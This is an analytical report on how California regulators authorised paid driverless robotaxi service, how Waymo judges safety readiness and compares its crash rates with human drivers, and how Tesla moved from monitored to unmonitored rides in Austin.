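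By November 2020, the Commission had decided to allow fares. It now reasoned that a free pilot was "meaningfully different from a fared service for both customer and company", so it wanted to learn about paid rides next. This is plausible, because someone who has paid to get to work will complain about a ten-minute detour that a curious visitor might enjoy, and a company that depends on fares has to take that complaint seriously.

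There was much less evidence for driverless rides than for drivered ones. Seven companies had joined the drivered pilot and reported more than 600,000 miles between them, but none had received a driverless pilot permit. The Commission therefore authorised paid driverless service before any company had carried the public free under the Commission's driverless programme. Waymo had argued that the case for fares was the same with or without a driver. That may be true of the fare itself, but 600,000 miles with an employee at the wheel provide little evidence of what passengers do when they are alone in the car. The Commission relied on the DMV to judge the driving and on written plans to deal with the passengers.

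Companies and business groups expected fares to produce more realistic feedback, help cover costs and attract investment to California. Transport agencies in Los Angeles and San Francisco replied that testing should serve safety and public policy, not revenue. The strongest argument against allowing fares came from the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance, which said they would encourage companies to put large numbers of cars on the road before anyone understood the cars' effects.

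The cities also proposed a "sandbox", in which companies could charge passengers only where the local government agreed. The Commission refused because it thought local vetoes would create a patchwork of rules and complicate trips between cities. San Francisco's two transport agencies asked for a rehearing in December 2020. The CPUC's *Order Modifying Certain Holdings of Decision 20-11-046 and Denying Rehearing* (2021) changed parts of the decision but still allowed paid service.

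### The passenger safety plan and the data

Since 2020, any company that wants to carry the public without a driver has had to submit a passenger safety plan, whether or not it charges. The company must explain how it will:

- limit the risks of riding without a driver, and respond to danger inside or outside the car, such as a hostile person;
- teach passengers about the technology and the safety procedures;
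- help them find the right car, and get in and out safely;
- let them contact staff during the ride, with an expected response time;
- handle complaints;
- make all of this work for passengers with disabilities.

A company that wants strangers to share a car must also explain, in a plan, how it will prevent and respond to assault and harassment. Los Angeles's transport department and the Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group, wanted an attendant aboard every shared driverless ride, at least during testing. The Commission instead required only the plan and opened it to public comment.

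Asking about these problems before the first passenger gets in makes sense, but a plan only describes what a company intends to do. The Commission did not set a maximum response time or a pass mark, and nothing on the list requires the company to keep its vehicles out of the way of fire engines.

Permits that allowed fares also required companies to report more data. In the pilots, companies reported quarterly on each car's miles in passenger service, the distance to each pickup, the time between trips, the number of passengers, and how many requests for accessible rides they met. In deployment, they also reported the time of each trip and its start and end points, by postcode and census tract. Companies also had to report complaints, incidents and any sums paid out over them. Cruise warned that even a few exact locations could identify a rider, but the Commission thought census tracts, which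 generally have 2,500 to 8,000 residents, were broad enough. It chose not to collect data on fares.

Most of this information would help show who gets service and how much extra traffic that service creates, but not how often cars stopped in front of buses, which became the main complaint in San Francisco.

### The August 2023 vote

In December 2022, Waymo applied to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. Four days later, Cruise, which could already charge for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco, applied to charge for them across the city at all hours. According to the CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19144*, Waymo's DMV approval covered driving at any hour, in rain and fog, and on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph.

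By then, city officials had spent months dealing with stranded cars. The transport agencies had counted 92 reports of unplanned stops by Cruise cars between late May and the end of 2022, most on streets with public transport. In January 2023, firefighters broke a Cruise car's window to stop it from driving over their hoses. By early August, the fire department had logged 55 reports that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, objected that her crews could not look after a car while fighting a fire.

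The city wanted the companies to expand in steps, with limits on where, when and how many cars they ran, and to report more. It did not ask for a ban. At the time, companies had to report disengagements to the DMV during testing but not in deployment. Federal rules covered crashes, and the CPUC's quarterly reports covered trips and complaints. A car in paid service could block a tram for 20 minutes without the stop appearing in any regular report, so the city would have lost information as the service grew.

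The companies based their case on crash data. Cruise said its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers would have been in comparable conditions. Waymo had reported no injuries in its first million miles without a driver. Both cited the deaths human drivers cause every year. Disability groups told the Commission that blind passengers could travel without depending on a driver's goodwill. The companies also argued that they had met every requirement in the 2020 decision and that the Commission therefore had no reason to refuse.

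Each side's numbers did little to answer the other's main point. Cars with a low crash rate can still stop where they block a fire engine. But the 55 reports were only a count, and nobody could say how likely a given car was to get in the way without knowing how many emergency scenes the cars had passed. The city had asked for data that would have settled much of the dispute.

On 10 August, after more than six hours of public comment, the commissioners approved both applications by three to one, with no limit on the number of cars. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former lawyer for Cruise, acknowledged that the Commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but said he believed they could make the roads safer. Genevieve Shiroma voted no because she first wanted more information about the cars' effect on emergency crews.

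The Commission's formal reasons were narrower than the public argument. Staff only had to check that the companies held the right DMV permits and that their passenger safety plans met the 2020 requirements, while the Commission left the safety of the driving to the DMV. According to the CPUC's later *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the Commission had treated many of the objections as complaints about policy, which its procedure for these applications does not allow.

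I think the Commission followed its own rules, but the result was unsatisfactory. The city could argue about fire engines at a public hearing before the Commission, which did not regulate the driving. The DMV regulated it but held no comparable hearing on individual permits.

Even after a refusal, both companies could have kept running empty cars under their DMV permits and giving free rides under the CPUC's pilot. The vote gave them more reason to expand, since each additional car could now earn money at any hour. The taxi workers had raised much the same risk three years earlier.

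On 16 August, San Francisco's transport and planning agencies asked the Commission to suspend Cruise's and Waymo's approvals, and in September they applied for rehearings, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. The DMV then suspended Cruise's permits after a crash, and in November the Commission put Cruise's wider approval on hold. Waymo's approval remained in force after a legal challenge.

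In November 2024, 15 months after the vote, the Commission gave the city much of the reporting it had asked for by adopting new requirements for both pilots and deployment. Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements* reported that companies must now file details of individual incidents, including traffic citations, stoppages and collisions. They must also report any collision to the Commission and the federal road safety regulator within one day.

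### Expansion since the vote

Once a company has permission to charge for driverless rides, it no longer needs a vote of the commissioners to add territory. It submits a revised passenger safety plan, and staff can approve the plan if it fits the existing rules.

| What Waymo wanted to add | Filed with the CPUC | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
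| More of the Peninsula, and San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

The DMV approved the new territory in November 2025, which let Waymo remove its safety drivers in San Diego. Waymo could not charge for driverless rides there until the CPUC gave its most recent approval on 14 August, less than three weeks before the public launch. Waymo also has permission to operate in far more places than it serves. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, reported that the permission included Sacramento and all of Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, but that Waymo would expand gradually.

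San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted cities to have a say and worried about the effect on the taxi trade. Waymo replied that none of these objections concerned whether its safety plan was adequate. The CPUC agreed, and again referred questions about driving to the DMV and policy questions to a separate rulemaking.

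Even so, staff asked Waymo in May for more information about how it kept unaccompanied minors out of its cars and protected riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, the restrictions it could place on the service, and its messages to passengers. The review had thus come to cover stalled fleets, at least where they affected the people inside the cars.

### The rules under revision

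The CPUC (2025) opened a rulemaking, R.25-08-013, on 28 August 2025. Its subjects include driver-assistance systems, privately owned self-driving cars, and partnerships between robotaxi companies and other carriers. The most detailed result so far is the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed on 4 September 2026. It has no legal force unless the Commission votes for it.

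Baker's proposal would make the free and paid programmes more alike. The CPUC currently publishes the operational design domain only for driverless deployment. The proposal would extend this to the driverless pilot and drivered deployment, with a map, permitted hours, road types, weather and speeds. Tesla objected that these details could be trade secrets, but the DMV already posts most of them for driverless permits, so the objection looks weak. The proposal would also let companies in the driverless pilot carry passengers free to and from airports if the airport agreed and the safety plan covered the risks there.

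The proposal would also set out how a company gets its passenger permit back after a suspension. The DMV would first have to restore its own permit, and then the company would have to show the CPUC that it had fixed the problem. CPUC staff could approve most cases without a vote. San Francisco's transport agency and airport wanted staff to have that power only for drivered pilots, and never where the suspension involved safety or misleading the Commission or customers. Under Baker's version, staff could refer a disputed case to the commissioners but would not always have to.

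Other changes would mainly reduce paperwork. A company already in a programme would not have to repeat the 30 days of road experience when it changed its operating area. It also would not need an exemption from inspecting equipment that its car lawfully lacks. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had needed one because its car has no windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer. The Commission plans a separate decision on whether children may ride alone.

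None of this would give cities the power they have sought since 2020. The Commission could have voted on the proposal as early as 8 October, but it was still adopting new rules at the end of that month, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. On 29 October, Uber and Lyft drivers and public employees rallied outside its meeting to demand more local control. Separately, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill on 30 September that sets new emergency response requirements for autonomous vehicle companies, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*.

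### Who can carry passengers

The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* does not reliably show which companies are operating on the road. In August 2026 it still listed Ghost Autonomy, which closed in 2024, and three suspended permits for Cruise, whose robotaxi business General Motors shut down. It omitted Nuro, which Awan (2026) reported had received a drivered pilot permit in May. With Nuro added, the permits that summer were as follows.

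| Company | Permits from the CPUC |
|---|---|
| Waymo | All four programmes |
| Zoox | Drivered pilot and driverless pilot |
| Nuro | Drivered pilot |
| Aurora, AutoX, Ghost Autonomy, Motional | Drivered pilot |
| Cruise | Drivered deployment, driverless pilot and driverless deployment, all suspended |

Nuro's permits show that a company can be further along with one agency than with the other. Nuro also held a DMV driverless testing permit, so it could send out a car with no one aboard, but it could carry the public only with a safety driver and could not charge. Zoox could carry passengers without a driver, and did so free in San Francisco. Funk (2026) reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* that at the end of July Zoox had federal clearance to charge but still needed state approval.

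Tesla was not on the list. When it began selling rides in the Bay Area in 2025, it used an ordinary charter-party permit and kept a human driver at the wheel, because it was legally running a car service with driver assistance. Waymo was the only company in the table with an active permit to charge the public for rides with no one in the driver's seat.

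## Waymo in Phoenix: fares first, then no driver

Waymo began charging passengers in Phoenix, Arizona, in late 2018, with a safety driver in every car. It had run cars with nobody in the driver's seat about a year earlier, but it did not offer the general public rides without a safety driver until October 2020. That paid service, in the Phoenix suburbs, opened almost three years before California let Waymo do the same.

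| When | What began | Driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | The first ride without a driver, in Austin, Texas | Empty |
| 2017 | Rides for selected "early riders" in Phoenix | Safety driver |
| Late 2017 | Test driving in Phoenix with no one at the wheel | Empty |
| Late 2018 | Paid rides through the Waymo One app | Safety driver |
| Summer 2019 | Driverless rides for a few hundred early riders | Empty |
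| October 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public | Empty |

The passenger in 2015 was Steve Mahan, the retired director of a centre for blind people, who had lost his sight years earlier. Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, recalled in *Waymo is Opening Its Fully Driverless Service to the General Public* that the car had a top speed of 25 mph. Mahan rode without a driver three years before anyone paid for a ride, but one trip in a slow car is very weak evidence of how a taxi service would perform.

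When Waymo One launched, the company said it eventually meant to remove the safety drivers, according to New Atlas. Customers paid fares before they could ride without a driver. In San Francisco, Cruise got permission to run cars without a driver before it got permission to charge fares. Completing either step first does not remove the need for the other. Waymo's fares in 2018 showed that people would pay for the trip, but an employee was still there to correct the driving.

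By early 2020, Waymo was providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Phoenix, of which 5% to 10%, or between 50 and 200, were driverless. Driverless trips made up an even smaller share of the mileage. By September 2020, Waymo had recorded 20 million self-driving miles, of which 74,000 were driverless. Of those, 65,000 were driven in Phoenix after the start of 2019, or about 100 miles a day for the whole driverless fleet. Cars with safety drivers covered nearly 17,000 miles a day in the same area in 2019.

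Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reported that early riders had signed agreements not to discuss those driverless rides publicly. Waymo got their feedback, but outsiders learned little and could not collect accounts of missed pickups or odd stops.

From 8 October 2020, existing Waymo One customers could ride without a driver, bring friends and family, and tell anyone about it (Brasuell, 2020, *Waymo One Now Offering Fully Autonomous Rides to the General Public*). Waymo admitted new customers over the following weeks. In a later note on its announcement, Waymo (2020) said that it had worked through a long waiting list and that anyone in the United States could download the app and hail a car in the service area. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) specified that no human was controlling these cars, either on board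 or remotely.

Driverless rides went from a small minority to the entire service almost at once, partly because of the pandemic. Carscoops reported that Waymo planned to bring back rides with safety drivers later in the year, after fitting barriers between the front seats and the passengers. Those rides would cover 100 square miles, twice the driverless area. Waymo therefore still needed safety drivers outside the driverless area.

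### How Waymo decides that it is ready

In the same month, Waymo published *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, its account of how it makes these decisions. According to the paper, the company carries out a formal review before it uses new software, makes a major hardware change, removes the safety driver or significantly enlarges the operational design domain. Starting to charge fares is not on the list. This makes sense from an engineer's point of view, since payment does not affect how the software drives. But each review covers a specific use of the car, so it should catch any change in hours or destinations that comes with a paid service.

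The reviewers combine evidence about the vehicle, its driving and the people who run the fleet, starting with equipment failures. In an ordinary car, a driver can still brake or steer when powered assistance fails. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so Waymo specified duplicate steering and braking actuators and a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails. Engineers test the hardware on benches, on closed courses and on the road.

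Waymo judges the driving by whether the car avoids crashes, completes its trips and obeys traffic law. One programme puts the software through thousands of simulated emergencies, such as a pedestrian stepping out, in which it has to brake or steer immediately. Waymo compares the result with a model of how a human driver would have responded. The current model represents a sober driver who is watching the danger. This is a much tougher comparison than the average motorist, because real drivers are sometimes drunk or distracted.

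The emergencies that engineers choose to test may differ from those that occur in a city. Waymo therefore also estimates how the software would perform in ordinary driving, either by rerunning old trips in simulation or by driving on public roads with a safety driver and simulating only the moments after a takeover. A separate part of the review covers operations, including remote assistance, incident response and preventing fatigue among safety drivers.

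Before a launch, Waymo sets target rates for the particular area and vehicle, giving the most weight to severe crashes. It does not publish the targets or the emergency scenarios. Staff then have to turn many separate results into one decision without a formula. For example, they may have to decide whether to approve a new release that brakes better for cyclists but abandons more trips. The most important safety questions go to the Waymo Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. These executives know the system best, but some also have a direct interest in launching it.

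Waymo has since made this process more formal. In 2020, it described the safety case as one of several useful approaches proposed by others and said it relied on its own combination of methods. It now prepares its own safety case. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), an outside account of the newer method, explains that Waymo defines hazards and links them to explicit acceptance criteria. Waymo treats those criteria as predictions until the cars are in service. A separate "Case Credibility Assessment" examines whether the argument and its supporting evidence are credible.

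The emergency tests have also become a defined step before driverless service in a new area. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the procedure. Engineers assemble scenarios for that area, run the candidate software through them, and add up the simulated collisions and serious injuries. They can compare the results with those of other methods and then change the scope or scale of the planned service, so a weak result could lead to a smaller launch rather than a cancellation.

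Waymo says its safety case provides an independent analysis of whether its approval process is appropriate, but does not say that outsiders perform that analysis. An outside auditor has reviewed its remote assistance programme. The decision to remove the driver still seems largely internal, which is why the crash data Waymo publishes matter so much.

### What would have happened without the takeover

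The most informative part of the 2020 evidence came from cars with a safety driver. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* covers 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019 and the 65,000 driverless miles in Phoenix. All of these miles fell within the conditions Waymo had approved for driverless cars there, which were roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, at any hour, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues counted every contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. They left out the 2020 miles with safety drivers because the pandemic had made traffic unusual.

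Waymo simulated what would have followed each takeover in four steps:

1. The simulation starts from the car's speed, position and direction just before the takeover. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the same version of the software and calculates where the car would have gone.
2. If the car's simulated path never overlaps with the recorded path of anyone else, the analysts count no contact.
3. If the paths do overlap, a model of human behaviour replaces the other person's recorded movements, because that person might have braked or swerved.
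4. If the two still touch, the analysts estimate the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step prevents false alarms. Suppose a Waymo slows for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again, so the motorist behind never needs to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo keeps slowing, and the recorded car behind would drive through it. A real motorist would probably have slowed down too.

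More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The remainder, together with the contacts that actually occurred, gave 47 events.

| Estimated severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| An airbag deploys in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

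Two of the 29 were real contacts that would have been somewhat worse without the takeover, and the other 27 occurred only in simulation. If the simulations are right, safety drivers prevented 27 of the 46 contacts that the cars would otherwise have had in 2019. The cars' actual crash record with safety drivers aboard is therefore not a reliable forecast of driverless performance.

In the only contact involving a driverless car, a motorist rear-ended it as it was slowing, and the motorist's airbag deployed. One event in 65,000 miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 12,000 miles to one in 2.6 million, a range too wide to show whether the driverless cars did better or worse than the supervised ones.

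The Waymo cars never left the road, hit a fixed object or struck a pedestrian or cyclist, even in simulation. Crashes of these kinds account for about 60% of deaths on comparable urban roads. Rear-end crashes made up 16 of the 47 events, and in 15 of those the other vehicle ran into the Waymo. Another 11 events involved drivers who failed to give way, including one who ran a red light at 36 mph.

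In all eight airbag cases, another driver had broken a rule or made an error, but a driver who follows the law can still be hard for others to share a road with. In four simulated crashes, someone tried to pass a Waymo on the right while it was slowing to turn right. In three others, a pedestrian or cyclist touched a Waymo that had just stopped, and Waymo's researchers acknowledged that the stop might have surprised the person. An experienced local driver might have avoided some of these.

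Several of the method's assumptions could affect the results. The human model gives one fixed response in each situation, but real drivers vary in how alert they are. Some simulated crashes might therefore never have happened, and some simulated near-misses might have been crashes. In the one head-on case, the analysts assumed that a driver travelling the wrong way at night would not react. They did not model second impacts, though in 95% of fatal crashes between vehicles in this kind of driving, there is either no second impact or none worse than the first. Outsiders cannot rerun the test because the behaviour models are Waymo's own.

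The absence of severe crashes is only weak evidence of safety. Waymo currently estimates that human drivers in the parts of Phoenix it serves have about one crash with a serious injury every ten million miles, so an average driver would have a slightly better than even chance of covering 6.1 million miles without one. Waymo's researchers acknowledged that they could not draw conclusions about severe crashes from this distance. They also said that the rate of minor contacts compared favourably with studies of ordinary driving, but considered the comparison too uncertain to rely on.

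### Other companies also rely on judgement

Waymo is not unusual in lacking a single pass mark. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, at nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. The interviewees described basing the move to the next stage on a combination of requirements, measurements, comparisons and engineering experience, and none had a universal threshold.

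One interviewee told Song and colleagues that their company released its system in phases, with mileage targets for each. Another said it was hard to know how much road testing was enough to call a system mature. Two admitted relying on accumulated experience when it was unclear whether testing was sufficient. The researchers also heard that shortages of time and equipment could limit testing or lead teams to accept known limitations.

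More testing would not solve all of this. One tester described serious failures that appeared occasionally and would not recur under the same conditions. Another interviewee explained that a model can behave differently after engineers compress it to run on a car's computer, so test results from development may not hold on the road. The companies could keep adding scenarios, but had no reliable way to tell when they had covered enough.

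Nine interviews can't show how common these practices are. None of the interviewees worked in the United States, seven came through the researchers' contacts, and most worked for vehicle manufacturers, not robotaxi companies. Still, their accounts fit Waymo's closely. If a universal threshold existed, someone at the nine companies would probably have mentioned it.

### Crash rates without a driver

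Waymo no longer has to rely so heavily on simulated takeovers. Its fleet had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, including 92.1 million in Phoenix, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact* page. The total was just over 220 million in March (Quartz, 2026). At that pace, the fleet covers the 74,000 driverless miles of 2020 in about three hours.

The table compares Waymo with human drivers in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. Rates are the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles. Waymo plots its own confidence intervals on a chart. The intervals in the table are approximate; they come from a standard calculation on the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures, and ignore any uncertainty in the human benchmark.

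| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Even with so few crashes, the difference is far too large to be explained by chance. In Phoenix, where human drivers do better than in San Francisco, the reduction was 71% for crashes with any injury and about 90% for those with a serious injury.

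This comparison depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, and counts them regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police reports and traffic estimates from the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses. It then weights the human data toward the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to account for crashes not reported to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

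The benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. It is the right comparison for estimating how a city's road safety would change if Waymo replaced average traffic, but not for deciding whether a Waymo is safer than a sober taxi driver in a new car. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo comes closer to answering the second question. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent-model cars. The main comparison also cannot adjust for time of day, and it leaves out freeways, where Waymo suspended its service in 2026.

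Waymo acknowledges that it is also too early to compare deaths separately. Analysts cited by Quartz noted that catastrophic crashes are rare and that the cars were restricted to urban roads Waymo had already mapped. Waymo has studied fatal crashes by reconstructing ones that human drivers had in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb. Its simulated car avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations show that the car could avoid many fatal human mistakes, but they don't measure how often it would make fatal mistakes of its own.

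The most detailed peer-reviewed results are in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's researchers, which covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Crashes between vehicles at intersections that caused any injury were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo.

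The reductions in junction and single-vehicle crashes are consistent with the results of *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study by other researchers that doesn't use Waymo's mileage. It compares the mix of crash types for all companies that filed federal reports on driverless cars between 2021 and 2024. However, the mix can't show whether crashes are rarer overall, since a company could have a small share of junction crashes because its cars had many other crashes.

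Rear-end crashes are still Waymo's main weakness. In its figures up to June 2026, they accounted for 88 of roughly 183 injury crashes, although that was 48% fewer than the benchmark. The federal counts include crashes in which a motorist hits a stationary Waymo, even if the Waymo caused the crash by stopping unexpectedly. But Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data do not count untouched vehicles either. If a motorcyclist swerved round a stranded Waymo and hit a van, the comparison would not include the crash.

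### Empty trips and trips with passengers

Waymo's published crash rates do not separate empty trips from trips with a passenger. A rider-only mile is one driven without a human driver, whether the car is taking a customer to the airport, going to collect the next customer or returning to the depot to charge. The published rates do not include the share of those miles driven with people aboard.

Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, which gives them an advantage in injury comparisons, because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt. Waymo acknowledges this but points out that its measure includes injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. Its better argument is that airbags deploy in a Waymo whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Empty seats therefore probably don't explain most of the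 reduction.

Even if half of the miles were empty and every injury crash happened in the other half, Waymo's injury rate with a passenger aboard would be about 1.35 per million miles. That is twice its overall rate but still 64% below the human benchmark. The true figure is probably lower, since an empty car can also injure a pedestrian.

The overall comparison therefore still holds, but passengers cannot work out their own risk from it. For example, an empty car doesn't open its doors into a cycle lane or let someone out beside fast traffic at a kerbside stop. If injuries from such stops became more common while empty miles grew even faster, the combined rate could keep falling. Separate figures for trips with and without passengers would show the increase. Companies already report some of this information to the CPUC.

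*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) calculated separate crash rates in San Francisco for supervised testing, driverless pilots and driverless deployment, with the stages defined by permit. It found that cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. Data on driverless deployment were limited because Cruise had reported only about a quarter of a million miles at that stage. Waymo has now driven enough miles for a much better comparison.

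### The order in a new city

In 2020, Waymo said that it entered a new place with people driving the cars manually, then turned on the automated driving system with a safety driver aboard, and removed the safety driver only after a readiness review. Its recent expansions fit this order. In Tokyo, Waymo began by collecting data in cars driven by people, according to an April 2025 Reuters report cited in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

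Waymo repeated the Phoenix order in San Francisco, where it could charge for rides with a safety driver well before it could charge for rides without one. It changed the order in San Diego and Denver, where it removed the safety drivers before letting the public hail a car.

When Waymo removes the driver before it starts selling rides, it doesn't have to build a paid service around employees it intends to remove. But it also learns less from ordinary customers while someone is still at the wheel. San Diego's first customers rode in cars with no driver. Customers in Phoenix had been able to buy rides for nearly two years before Waymo offered driverless rides to all of them.

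## Tesla in Austin: paying passengers before empty cars

Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, almost six months before it confirmed that it was testing cars there with no one aboard. In *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*, Condon (2025) reported that the service started with 10 or 12 cars in a limited area. The car was called "driverless" in the article's photo caption, but an employee rode in the passenger seat in case of trouble, and other staff monitored the cars remotely.

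| When | What changed | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | Customers start paying for rides | Safety monitor in the front passenger seat; remote staff |
| September 2025 | Tesla moves the monitor to the driver's seat | That employee, now with a steering wheel; remote staff |
| 14 December 2025 | Musk confirms testing with no one aboard | Remote staff |
| 22 January 2026 | A few cars carry customers with no employee aboard | Remote staff; on at least one ride, apparently staff in a following car |
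| August 2026 | The whole Austin fleet appears to run without monitors | Remote staff |
| 3 September 2026 | Cars with no steering wheel or pedals reach the streets | Remote staff |

Waymo had also charged fares in Phoenix before it removed the driver, but its employee sat at the wheel and could steer, which Tesla's monitor at first could not do. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors Are Now Testing* (2025) reported that Tesla had moved the monitor to the driver's seat in September. A monitor in that seat is effectively a safety driver, so Tesla went back to an earlier stage of testing while it was already charging fares, though the new arrangement was probably safer.

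On 14 December, after a video showed an empty Model Y driving through Austin, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that testing was under way "with no occupants in the car". People who ordered rides to check found employees still aboard. For the next five weeks, Tesla ran empty cars in Austin but kept an employee in every car that carried paying passengers.

Tesla began carrying the public in Austin without a safety monitor on 22 January 2026. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that "a few" cars would run without one and that their share of the fleet would grow, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (Levin, 2026) describes a rider's video in which a chase car seemed to follow the taxi. Staff in a chase car can't prevent a crash, but they can quickly reach a stranded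 passenger and move the taxi. The number of early rides that had a chase car is unknown.

In June, Tesla announced "unsupervised" robotaxis, its term for cars with no employee aboard, across the Austin metropolitan area (RTTNews, *Tesla Launches Robotaxi Service In Austin*). Tesla described where such cars could drive but did not say that every robotaxi was one of them. On 20 August, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported signs that the last monitors had gone. The evidence was two weeks of observations by RobotaxiTracker, a site that relies partly on reports from riders, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

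The Texas Tribune reported that the service had spread to five other cities in Texas and Florida by September, and that RobotaxiTracker had counted more than 200 Teslas running without an employee aboard. On 3 September, Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs onto Austin's streets. These two-seat cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so any human control has to come from outside the car.

However, even the use of a Cybercab doesn't show which stage Tesla has reached. In November, Tesla tested about two dozen of them around Detroit with temporary steering wheels and test drivers, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*.

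### Driving from another place

Tesla's remote staff can drive the cars as well as advise them. Most outsiders learned how this worked from crashes. In July 2025, a car in Austin stopped on a street and would not move forward, so the monitor asked for help. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) reports that a remote operator then took control, sped up, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove a car into a construction barricade.

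The two cars were travelling at 8 and 9 mph, according to Electrek (2026). Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither carried passengers. In July 2025, the monitor sat in the passenger seat and could not steer. By January, Tesla had moved its monitors to the driver's seat, so the employee could presumably have taken the wheel instead of asking for help. A third such crash followed in Houston, and Tesla reported it in July 2026.

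According to O'Kane, Tesla told lawmakers that remote staff may drive only below 10 mph, and that remote driving lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. At the burst water main, this could clear the lane in a minute or two. But remote drivers take over in exactly the places where the software has failed, such as roadworks, and they probably see less than a person on the spot.

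Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports and argued that they cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4. This goes too far if the operators only move cars that have already stopped, because a Level 4 system must be able to stop the car safely by itself but does not have to finish every trip. The argument would be much stronger if remote staff often had to take over moving cars to prevent crashes. In the July 2025 case, at least, the car was stationary when the operator took over.

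### What five weeks of empty driving could show

The first rides without an employee aboard came 39 days after Musk confirmed empty testing. Tesla did not publish how many empty cars it used or how far they drove. RobotaxiTracker counted 31 cars in the whole Austin fleet in mid-December, and Jalopnik described the empty testing as limited.

Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's paid service had covered about 700,000 miles by the end of November and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January, or roughly 2,200 miles a day in between. California requires 50,000 miles on a driverless testing permit before a company can offer paid driverless service. To cover that distance in 39 days, Tesla's empty cars would have had to average about 1,300 miles a day, more than half the pace of the entire paid fleet. That was possible, but seems unlikely for a limited test.

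Suppose instead that Tesla had used five empty cars and each drove 100 miles a day. They would have covered 19,500 miles. By the rule of three, no crashes over that distance would show only that the crash rate was probably below one in 6,500 miles, a rate that would be terrible for a human driver.

Five weeks is long enough to find common faults, such as cars that stop for no reason or slow responses to requests for help. It also gives a company some practice recovering cars with no employee inside. It cannot show much about rare crashes or anything about passengers.

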